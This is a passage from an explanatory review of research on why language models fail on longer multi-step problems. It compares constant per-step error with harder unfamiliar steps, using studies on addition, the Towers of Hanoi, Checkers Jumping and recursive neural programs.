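The worked examples in a prompt can also be easier than the problems the model must solve. Stechly and colleagues tested this with Blocksworld, a planning problem about moving blocks. In their simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is one stack in a given order. The prompt showed how to build stacks of two and three blocks, and the tests asked for stacks of three to twenty. Choosing each step requires knowing only which block is on top and which block goes on it. The number of actions grows from four for a stack of three to 38 for a stack of twenty.

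GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 problems without help and 59.3% with a prompt written for exactly this version of the task. Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, with every prompt and all three models tested. Taking the most common of five answers didn't help.

Stechly and colleagues argue that the models match patterns in the examples and do not learn the procedure. They add that only the narrowest prompt kept most of the improvement, but their figures are less clear-cut. With a more general prompt, which explained how to solve any Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 reached 51.3% and Claude-3-Opus reached 37.1%, higher than Claude's 24.5% with the narrow prompt.

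Their other tasks suggest that the size of the state matters. When GPT-4-Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, examples with few flips were enough to keep its accuracy above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. The state in that task is one bit, however many flips there are. When the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, the text it had to build grew with every word, and accuracy collapsed. The answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. This is what one would expect from a model that can perform each step but loses track of where it is in the sequence.

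All of these models had seen an enormous amount of text, so nobody could say which steps were unfamiliar to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on four-letter strings. The models learned two operations, replacing each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet and moving the last letter to the front. Each problem applied two operations in a row, with the result of the first written out. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

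- **Length of the string.** Models that trained only on strings of four letters got 100% right at that length and 0% at lengths of two, three, five and six. They added or dropped letters to bring the trace back to its trained length.
- **Number of steps.** Models that trained on two-step problems failed on problems with one step and on problems with three.
- **Combination of steps.** Models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth. They wrote the intermediate result correctly every time and got the final answer right 0.01% of the time.
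- **Format.** Inserting stray tokens into the question did more damage than deleting tokens. Changes to the letters or to the names of the operations mattered far more than changes to the other words.

The failures on shorter strings and one-step problems are the most informative. Those problems are easier, so neither greater difficulty nor accumulated error can explain the failures, which leaves unfamiliarity. The combination test also matters for the reduction argument, because the models could not apply the letter replacement twice in a row when that pair was missing from training, even though they had practised the operation as both a first step and a second step.

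Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" and expect their findings to extend to large models, but the evidence for that is weaker. Their default model had four layers and only 32 numbers per token, and its training examples all had the same length, so nothing in them indicated that length could vary. Valle and Reid also found 0% accuracy at new depths after training on one depth, but accuracy rose when training included many depths. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen problems was generally enough for the models to handle new operations.

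### How far the limit moves

Larger models, better position schemes and longer training traces all help, and there are measurements for each.

Valle and Reid dealt with positions by leaving gaps in the position numbers during training, so that a short text could contain the position signals of a long one. They also skipped 15% of the steps at random, which varied the length of the traces. On the deeper strings that training had left out, the effects were as follows:

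| Training | Accuracy on deeper strings |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, ordinary positions | 49.3% |
| Direct answer, position gaps | 50.9% |
| Written trace, ordinary positions | 43.5% |
| Written trace, position gaps | 54.7% |
| Written trace, position gaps and skipped steps | 66.7% |

With ordinary positions, the trace was no better than a direct answer, probably because it was so much longer. The two changes together raised its accuracy by 23 points, but a third of the answers were still wrong. Training on longer traces, like training the Neural GPU on longer carries, extends the range the model can handle but does not remove the limit.

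Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters to answer directly, and all four failed on longer problems in the same way, with almost no difference due to size. But a model with 128 billion parameters, given worked examples with three coin flips in its prompt, could write a correct scratchpad for twenty. When the researchers then fine-tuned it with such examples in the prompt, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad. Models fine-tuned on scratchpads without examples in the prompt made abruptly more errors per step once the input was longer than in training.

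When the error rate per step is constant, errors accumulate only because there are more steps, so the steps of long problems were apparently no less familiar to the model here than those of short ones. But examples in the prompt gave no clear advantage on the programs that set variables, where the original model was poor. Anil and colleagues suggest that prompting extends skills the model already has, and that fine-tuning it on a new skill brings the old problem back.

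The limit is much higher for newer models that write long traces before answering. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included adding a list of numbers from 0 to 100 and checking whether a string of brackets is properly nested, with up to 500 items.

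Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items. For addition, the characteristic length of this decay was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. Across the five models, doubling this length took about 2.7 times as many parameters. On the longest bracket strings, the larger models did no better than guessing, and the smaller ones often failed to finish an answer within 75,000 tokens. Larger models needed about as many tokens as smaller ones to reach a correct answer.

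These models are much smaller than the strongest ones of 2026, and Laber and colleagues built on two different model families, which could account for some of the trend. The exponential shape is also hard to interpret. A fixed chance of error per number, about 1 in 26 for the smallest model and 1 in 364 for the largest, would produce the same curve even if no steps were unfamiliar. Laber and colleagues mention another possibility, that the models struggle to write traces longer than those they trained on. We can't tell these two explanations apart from accuracy on whole problems, and the same ambiguity affects the dispute over why reasoning models fail on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

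## Are large models' failures due to unfamiliar steps or accumulated slips?

Accuracy on whole answers falls as solutions get longer under either explanation, so studies can better distinguish the two when they record where the first mistake occurs or ask the model for one step at a time.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model gets every step wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the other steps. It completes an answer with *T* steps correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*:

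| Error per step | 31 steps | 100 steps | 255 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.001 | 96.9% | 90.5% | 77.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 73.2% | 36.6% | 7.7% | 0.004% |

Under this constant-error model, step *i* is the first wrong one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*i* − 1), a geometric distribution. The first mistake comes on average at step 1/*p*, or step 1,000 when *p* is 0.001. This doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so a language model that usually gets about 100 steps into a medium-sized problem before its first mistake should get about as far into a very large one.

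Step-level distribution shift raises the per-step error rate *p* on hard instances. If *p* is 0.001 on problems with 100 steps but 0.003 on problems with 1,000, the model solves 5% of the longer problems, compared with 37% if *p* had stayed at 0.001.

The rise may also be confined to a few steps. On a 1,000-step problem, a model might always get 999 steps right and get the other right 37% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole problem would be 37%, the same as with an error rate of 0.001 on every step. Asking the model five times at each step and taking the majority answer separates the two cases. If the slips are spread evenly, three of the five answers are almost never wrong at the same step, and accuracy rises to nearly 100%. If there is one hard step and the wrong answers agree, the majority is usually wrong too, and accuracy drops to about 26%.

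| What to measure | Constant error per step | Higher error on hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of accuracy, plotted against the number of steps | A straight line | A line that bends downwards |
| Position of the first mistake | The same on medium and large problems | Earlier on large problems |
| Accuracy on one step from a correct state | The same for easy and hard instances | Lower for hard instances |
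| Majority vote at every step | Removes almost all mistakes | Doesn't fix steps that the model usually gets wrong |

The other source of unfamiliar inputs is the model's own earlier mistakes, which can't affect the first mistake or a step that starts from a correct state.

### Accuracy on whole answers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, proposed the constant-error model as an "accuracy law" for an ideal reasoning model. The law states that accuracy equals exp(−λκ), where κ is the smallest number of elementary steps that solves the question and λ is a model-dependent decay rate. They assume that each step fails independently with the same probability *p*, so λ is approximately *p*. Because κ generally can't be computed, they tested two consequences of the law on ten open models with 1.5 billion to 80 billion parameters.

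If slips accumulate, accuracy should fall as steps are added. The researchers wrote 40 question templates with 30 versions each, where version *N* applies the same operation *N* times. The rank correlation between *N* and the logarithm of accuracy ran from −0.87 to −0.98 across the models. This doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because a rank correlation measures only how consistently accuracy falls. A per-step error rate that rises with *N* would also give a value close to −1.

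The other consequence is that accuracies should multiply. If a model gets one question right 80% of the time and an unrelated one right 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time when one prompt contains both. Zhang, Sun and colleagues joined 250 pairs of competition mathematics questions and found large departures from this rule in all ten models. The total deviation was between 0.69 and 2.37 times the total predicted logarithm of accuracy, where zero would be a perfect fit.

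Part of that deviation must be noise, because the researchers sampled only eight answers per question. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time will answer correctly all eight times in 43% of cases, which makes its estimated accuracy 100%. The measure also leaves out the direction of the deviation, so it doesn't show whether the joined questions were harder or easier than the rule predicts. These results don't confirm the constant-error model or point to unfamiliar steps.

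*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a very simple step rule. The prompt lists equalities between variables, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and asks whether two of the variables are equal. A question's depth is the smallest number of listed equalities that link the two variables. With 144 variables, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 got about 0.04% of questions wrong at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7.

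Zheng and colleagues attribute this to error accumulation, but the rise is too steep for a constant error rate per link. An error rate of 0.04% over three links corresponds to about 0.013% per link, which would give 0.09% over seven, a 2.3-fold increase. The measured increase was about 20-fold.

This could mean that the links in deep chains are harder, as step-level shift predicts, or that the model took more steps than the depth suggests. To find a chain of seven links, the model has to follow many links that lead nowhere. If each variable leads to 1.5 new ones on average, about 7 variables lie within three links of the start and about 48 within seven. A constant error rate per variable checked would then make the overall error rate almost seven times as high at depth seven as at depth three. Settling this would require counting the steps in the traces.

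Two smaller results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text matters even when the rule stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 made more errors when it answered ten questions about one set of equalities in a single conversation than when it answered one question per set. DeepSeek-V3.2, used without a chain of thought, did better when the prompt presented the task as finding connected points in a graph, which is probably a more common wording in its training text. The newer reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode on, had maximum error rates of about 1% at 144 variables, compared with about 3.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

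### Where long sums go wrong

A wrong answer to a long sum shows where the mistakes happened. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them from 2025, on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

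Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the errors:

- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might add 5,555,550 and 123,456 and write 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time.
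- In a close-carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from a column that totals 10, with the incoming carry included. Writing 147 + 255 = 302 is a close-carry error, because the tens total 10 and the hundreds digit should be 4.

Together these explained 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. The lowest share for any model was 55.6%. Claude's mistakes were mostly close carries, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments.

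Close carries are common in random sums, while long carry chains are rare. About a fifth of columns total 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries. To test the constant-error model, Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close carries and set *p* for each model to match its overall error rate on them. If *p* were 0.02, a model would get 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of these sums right. They then compared the number of close carries each model got right before its first mistake with the geometric distribution that this *p* implies.

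The two distributions were often close, especially for the open model Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to err on the last close carry than a constant error rate would imply, and models were generally more accurate on the lowest digits. So close-carry errors within a sum of this length look mostly like independent slips.

The test doesn't show whether *p*, the error rate per close carry, is the same for short and long sums. Bie and colleagues fitted it only to sums with 15 close carries. If *p* were three times as high in 75-digit sums as in 20-digit ones but constant within each sum, the fit would look just as good. Estimating *p* separately from sums with 5, 10 and 15 close carries would test this.

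Misalignment errors fit the constant-error model less well. Each one is a single misreading of where the digits are, and it can spoil almost the whole answer. How often it happens also depends on the form of the number. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it could do better on longer sums than on shorter ones. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves a shorter token at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues found the same pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to read digits in threes, but not in those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read them one at a time.

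If errors depended only on the number of digits, accuracy would fall steadily with length, so the peaks rule out that simple version of the constant-error model. They also show that the model's error rate depends on how the text presents the digits as well as on the digits themselves, which a step-level shift requires. But they aren't clear evidence of unfamiliarity, because numbers whose length isn't a multiple of three are common in ordinary text, and the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall.

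This study provides limited evidence about chains of thought because its prompt calls for only the answer, so the "steps" are the answer's digits. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models can also use hidden reasoning before answering, so it is unclear how many steps they took for each sum. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none improved accuracy significantly.

They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which was far more accurate because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. Code execution avoids the question of unfamiliar steps, because the model no longer adds columns itself.

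### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made a much more widely discussed claim about long chains of steps. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

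The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and they had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Their accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Towers of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference, even though they then only had to carry it out. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew.

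The collapse on its own is weak evidence of anything beyond slips. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move would produce a sharp drop in accuracy when plotted against the number of disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. A constant error of about 0.7% per move would give success rates of 81% at five disks, 43% at seven, 18% at eight and 3% at nine.

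Critics raised two objections to the experiments. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, as its short title runs, argued that the models ran out of room to write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates 10 tokens per move, after correcting an earlier figure of 5. At that rate, how many disks fit into the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed depends on how often the model writes out its list of moves:

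| How the model writes its moves | Largest puzzle that fits |
|---|---|
| One complete list | 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) |
| One list while thinking and one in the answer | 11 disks (about 41,000 tokens) |
| The whole list again after every move | 6 disks (about 20,000 tokens) |

The last case would put the limit almost exactly where the collapse began. But the prompt asked for a complete list only with each solution the model considered and in the final answer, not after every move. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came long before the limit, around move 40 for eight disks. Even a model that rewrote its list after every move would have used only about 8,000 tokens by then. Shojaee and colleagues also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

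The other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three people can't bring more than five pairs across, so the original experiments scored models on impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the correction and kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They noted that the models mostly failed even at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

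The correction matters for Shojaee and colleagues' claims about reasoning, but River Crossing does little to show whether models fail because of slips or unfamiliar steps. Solving it takes a search among possible crossings, because no fixed rule gives the next move. The researchers suspect that models fail early on it partly because the web contains few examples of the larger versions, but they didn't test this familiarity explanation.

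The positions of the first mistakes are more useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If first mistakes at eight disks come around move 40 on average, *p* is about 1 in 40 under the constant-error model, and at that rate Claude would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 46% of the time. So the error rate per move seems to have been much higher with eight disks than with five.

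Claude also went wrong within 50 moves with 12 disks but got past 100 moves with 10. The best solution for 12 disks starts with all 1,023 moves of the best solution for 10, because the ten smallest disks have to reach the third peg before the eleventh can move. During those moves, the only difference between the puzzles is the two large disks that stay at the bottom of the first peg. A constant error rate wouldn't produce an earlier failure on the larger puzzle.

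A gap between 50 and 100 could be partly chance, though, because with 25 attempts per size, the average position of the first mistake is uncertain by about a fifth of its value. The scoring also accepted any legal move, so the model may have taken different routes through the two puzzles. First mistakes came around move 40 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten, so the error rate didn't rise steadily with size.

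Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. Language models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, but setting the "temperature" to zero makes them pick the most probable token every time. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved in 18.2% of attempts with sampling. The researchers concluded that sampling isn't the main cause. But there is only one eight-disk puzzle, and at temperature zero the model gives essentially the same answer every time, so the test amounts to a single attempt, which would fail about 82% of the time even with sampling.

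The first mistakes are evidence against a constant error rate per move, but they can't show why the rate rose. The cause might be the larger state, the longer trace, or the model giving up on puzzles it predicts will be too long.

### One step from a correct state

In the more direct test described earlier, the researcher gives the model correct work from a hard instance, has it write the next step, and compares its error rate with the rate on easy instances. For puzzles like these, a program can supply the correct states and check each step.

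The comparison is fair only if the traces are equally long. Step 200 of a hard problem follows 199 others, while an easy problem may have only 31 steps, so a higher error rate at step 200 could come from the state or from the long text before it. The Towers of Hanoi offers matched pairs because the first 255 moves for 12 disks are the complete solution for eight. A researcher could put the same 199 moves before both states, so that they differ only in the four largest disks. Leaving the trace out of both prompts would also test the effect of the state, but not the effect of length.

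Comparing low error rates also requires many samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 23,500 steps of each kind. Because an average can hide a few very hard steps, the model should attempt each step more than once.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, although their aim was to solve a very large puzzle. They gave each move to a separate model call. The prompt contained the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new positions. Because a program can compute every correct position, they could estimate the error rate per step from a random sample of steps without solving the puzzle first.

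The error rate differed between models but stayed remarkably stable as the researchers added disks. The model they chose for the full puzzle was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They drew answers for each move until one was ahead by *k* votes. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

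1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

They calculated that *k* = 3 would be enough for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, which by this formula implies an error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36% per step. At 0.1%, a vote with *k* = 3 picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps. Without voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle right would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The system solved it without a single error.

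For the Towers of Hanoi, the evidence favours accumulated slips over unfamiliar states. A configuration of 20 disks was no harder to process than a smaller one, and voting removed the errors, as it should when they are mostly random. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini never failed the same step twice. If about ten steps had been consistently too hard, it would have failed them in both runs.

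A few steps did have much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also found that responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. They discarded long or badly formatted answers, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues left out the trace, so their experiment can't show how a long trace affects errors. A rough comparison suggests that it matters. A model with an error rate of 0.1% per step would solve the nine-disk puzzle 60% of the time without voting, but DeepSeek-R1 never solved it when it had to write the whole solution at once. The models and prompts differ, though. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the disk positions at every step, while Shojaee and colleagues asked only for a list of moves.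 A model that doesn't write the positions down has to work them out from all the moves so far, and this task changes and grows with every step.

### Steps that stay wrong

Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from *The Illusion of Thinking*, gives a different result. In it, *n* red and *n* blue pieces stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the two groups must swap places. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so 15 pieces of each colour take 255 moves, as many as the Towers of Hanoi with eight disks.

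In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy and one correct state at a time, without tools, and sampled each step of Checkers Jumping 50 times. The error rate was close to zero on most steps, but on a few it was above 50% for OpenAI's o4-mini at 12 or more pieces of each colour and for GPT-5.2 at 15. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

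GPT-5.2's success rates with one call per step show the effect of these hard steps:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Solved with one answer per step | Solved with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% |

Voting worked almost perfectly at 14 and 16 but failed completely at 15 and 17, where there was at least one step that the model usually got wrong. A constant error rate can't produce this pattern, because accuracy would fall smoothly as the number of moves grew.

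In most errors on the hardest steps, the model chose the right move but miscopied the board. When a red piece joined a long block of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece to a long blue block. The step rule is the same for every board, but larger puzzles contain longer blocks of identical pieces. The Towers of Hanoi has no such blocks because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the positions on the board, but they did not test this.

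This is the best evidence here that *p* rises on hard instances, because the model started from a correct state and had no long trace to read. It is less certain that unfamiliarity is the cause. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol, so these steps might be hard however often the model had practised them. But different models failed on largely different steps, so the board alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

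The text before a step also changed its error rate, sometimes for the better. The hardest step for GPT-5.2 with 15 pieces of each colour was step 63. The model got it right 50% of the time when it started from that step's own state, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two or three steps earlier, though the state at step 63 was always the same. This means that testing a step from its bare state can overstate its difficulty in a full trace. Pushkin and Abbé also used this effect in their method, which has the model predict several steps ahead from nearby states and then takes a vote. The method solved all of GPT-5.2's puzzles with 13 to 16 pieces of each colour and 80% of those with 17.

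Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, at its low reasoning setting. Neither they nor the other studies here report a comparison at matched trace lengths, so the effect of a long correct trace on a strong model's error per step remains unmeasured. Giving models tools wouldn't help to measure it, because they could use code instead of writing out each step. Pushkin and Abbé cite a critique of Shojaee and colleagues in which the same models that failed to write out the moves could write a Python function that generated them all.

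## Can a procedure be written so that every step stays familiar?

The Checkers Jumping steps that GPT-5.2 kept getting wrong involved long blocks of identical pieces, which small boards don't contain. A designer can't change the puzzle but can often choose what the model reads at each step. With some choices, every step input in a large instance also occurs in a small one.

The most complete example predates modern language models. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (Reed and de Freitas, 2016). Its controller is a recurrent network that carries out a procedure by calling subprograms such as "add this column" or "move left". For addition, a grid with four rows holds the two numbers, the carries and the answer. A pointer marks one cell in each row, and the controller reads only those four cells.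 Ordinary code moves the pointers and writes the digits. The controller trains on records that list every call of a correct run in order.

### A blank memory for every call

Length can still affect the controller through the hidden state that it carries from one step to the next. The original addition program was a loop, so its hidden state at column 50 depended on the 49 columns before it, and no short sum could produce that state. Cai and colleagues rewrote the training records so that the program called itself after each column:

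```
Loop                     Recursion
ADD                      ADD
  add column 1             add column 1
  move left                move left
  add column 2             ADD  (blank memory)
  move left                  add column 2
  add column 3               move left
  move left                  ADD  (blank memory)
  ...                          add column 3
                               ...
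```

The interpreter sets the hidden state to zero whenever a subprogram starts and restores the caller's state when it ends. Every column therefore starts with the same hidden state, and each call takes the same few steps in a 5,000-digit sum as in a three-digit one.

For addition, recursion made little difference when there was enough training data. After training on 200 sums of up to three digits, the recursive version and the loop both added correctly at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. After training on just five one-digit sums, only the recursive version could add long numbers whose columns all came from those five sums.

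The gap was much larger for bubble sort, which passes along a list again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Training used 100 lists of just two numbers. These are the shares of 30 random lists that each version sorted correctly:

| Version | Lists of 2 | Lists of 3 | Lists of 4 | Lists of 8 | Lists of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops only | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
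| One loop made recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All three loops made recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Making only the outer loop recursive clears the memory after each full pass, but the inner loops still run once for every neighbouring pair, so their hidden state depends on the length of the list. When all three loops are recursive, every comparison starts from a blank memory, even though sorting 90 numbers takes 8,010 of them (90 passes of 89).

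Quicksort, which splits a list around one element and then sorts the two parts, gave a similar result. After training on four lists of five numbers, the recursive version sorted every test list correctly, including those of 70 numbers. The loop version correctly sorted 73.3% of lists of 11 numbers, 30% of lists of 20 and none of the lists of 70.

### Checking every case once

Thirty correct lists out of thirty are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, so a test like this can't establish that a program is right. Recursion allows something stronger. Because each call starts from a blank memory and lasts a limited number of steps, it can receive only finitely many different sequences of inputs. Cai and colleagues list them and check them all:

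1. Start from everything the controller could observe when the main program begins on a valid problem.
2. Follow the correct program from each starting point, note what the controller could observe after every operation, and continue until nothing new turns up.
3. Find a set of problems, called the verification set, that between them produce every sequence on the list.
4. Run the trained network on those problems and compare its choices with those of the correct program.

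If they all match, the controller correctly handles every sequence that a problem of any size can produce. In the coverage bound, ε and δ are then both exactly 0, so the bound is 0 for any number of steps.

| Task | Training examples | Largest training example | Problems in the verification set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 3 digits | 20,181 |
| Topological sort | 6 | 7 points | 73 |
| Quicksort | 4 | 5 numbers | 1 list of 10 |
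| Bubble sort (reads comparisons only) | 3 | 7 numbers | 1 list of 10 |

Counting cases gives the same figure for addition. Each call handles one column and then moves to the next, so what it reads depends on two adjacent columns. Their four digits have 10,000 combinations, and the incoming carry doubles this to 20,000. The leftmost column has no next column. It adds 100 cases without a carry but only 81 with one, because a number of two or more digits can't begin with 0.

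The 200 training sums contained at most 600 of these 20,181 cases, so the network got at least 97% of them right without having seen them. The coverage bound was far too pessimistic here. But only the check could show that, and it applies to one network after training, so it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a network that passes.

Compiling the list of cases takes careful reasoning, and small design choices affect how hard that is. Cai and colleagues dropped an earlier version of quicksort that worked just as well in practice, because its extra functions and observations made it harder to analyse. The bubble sort they verified also differs from the one trained on lists of two. The original controller read the two numbers themselves, which made the list of cases much longer. The verified one reads only whether the left number is at most as large as the right, and signals for the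 ends of the list being sorted.

### Hiding the values that grow

Reading the result of a comparison instead of the two numbers also keeps the input familiar as values grow, since "the left one is larger" looks the same for 7 and 3 as for 7,000 and 3,000. The researchers did something similar for topological sort, which orders the points of a network so that every arrow leads forwards. The program colours each point to record whether it has visited it. The controller reads the colour of the current starting point, the colour of the next neighbour and whether the stack is empty. That allows at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, most of which can't occur at any given moment.

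The controller never reads a point's number. Cai and colleagues explain that showing it the numbers would make larger graphs difficult for it, because training on small graphs never includes large numbers. When the controller decides to add the current point to the answer, ordinary code copies the point's number, whatever it is.

So the guarantee depends on code fetching the items, comparing the numbers and maintaining the stack, while the network only chooses the next operation. A transformer that writes a chain of thought has to do all of these jobs itself, by reading its own text.

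### Marking the next item in the text

The tags that Xiao and Liu place under the digits to add next do the work of the pointers. They trained small transformers on short problems with tagged traces, then tested them on sets that reached much greater lengths:

| Task | Longest in training | Accuracy stays at 100% up to | Accuracy in the longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 bits | 999 bits | 100% (up to 999 bits) |
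| Arithmetic with remainders after dividing by 7 | 19 symbols | 99 symbols | 91.8% (up to 999 symbols) |
| Addition | 7 digits | 30 digits | 77.5% (up to 50 digits) |
| Multiplication | 5 digits | 10 digits | 61.4% (up to 25 digits) |

The addition and multiplication tests draw lengths evenly from one digit upwards, so accuracy on the longest numbers alone must be lower than the figures in the last column. Versions of addition and multiplication without tags did not generalize beyond the trained lengths.

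Xiao and Liu attribute the decline to attention. They plotted the model's attention as it multiplied 123 by numbers of three, nine and eighteen digits, and the weight on the digit it needed shrank as the numbers got longer. Parity fits this account, because its tag sits beside the bit it refers to, so the model doesn't have to search, and accuracy didn't fall. Addition has to gather items from three places. But the modular arithmetic also needs only one stretch of text and still lost some accuracy, so searching is probably not the only difficulty.

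The tags also take a lot of work to design. The multiplication scheme stacks eleven lines, with marks for the ends of each number, the digits in use, the output position and the carry. Xiao and Liu describe an automatic method that repeatedly finds a context leading to two different outputs and adds a tag to separate them, until none are left. They say it takes too much computation to be practical.

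Other researchers mark which digits belong to the same column, using either labels or positions. Index hints give digits in the same column the same letter, so 47 + 85 becomes a4b7 + a8b5. Position coupling gives them the same position signal. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* notes that one set of formatting choices let models trained on 40-digit addition reach almost perfect accuracy at 100 digits, but that such methods are specific to addition.

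### Reading only the latest state

Tags help the model find its place in the question, but the trace still gets longer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of trace length on its own. Each problem had 24 points joined in either one ring or two, and the model had to say whether two of the points were in the same ring. The trace moved from point to point, taking 6 steps in training and 12 in the test, while the question stayed the same size.

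With an ordinary scratchpad, the model solved walks of 6 steps perfectly but failed on walks of 12, although every step was the same lookup. Abbe and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the number of steps. They used what they call an inductive scratchpad, in which the model writes each new state as if the text contained only the question and the latest state. To do this, they masked the earlier states and renumbered the positions so that the latest state always comes straight after the question. The model could then handle the longer walks.

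The gains were limited when the question also grew longer. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits reached 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one format extended models' range from 10 digits to 18, and a less natural one extended it from 4 to 26. Much of the remaining difficulty is probably in finding the right digit in a longer question, since the inductive scratchpad doesn't shorten the question.

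*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* changes the question too. The name comes from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes one cell of a tape at a time. Each line of a Turing Program copies the previous line with a small edit. In this trace of 3247 + 185, letters from *a* to *j* stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the pair to add:

```
3247+185
324h+18f (1,2)
32e+1i   (1,32)
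3c+b     (0,432)
d+^      (0,3432)
3432
```

In the second line, *h* and *f* are 7 and 5, which make 12, so the bracket holds a carry of 1 and the digit 2. The next line drops the 7 and 5 and marks the next pair. The digits to add are always the last ones in each number, so the model never has to count to find the right column.

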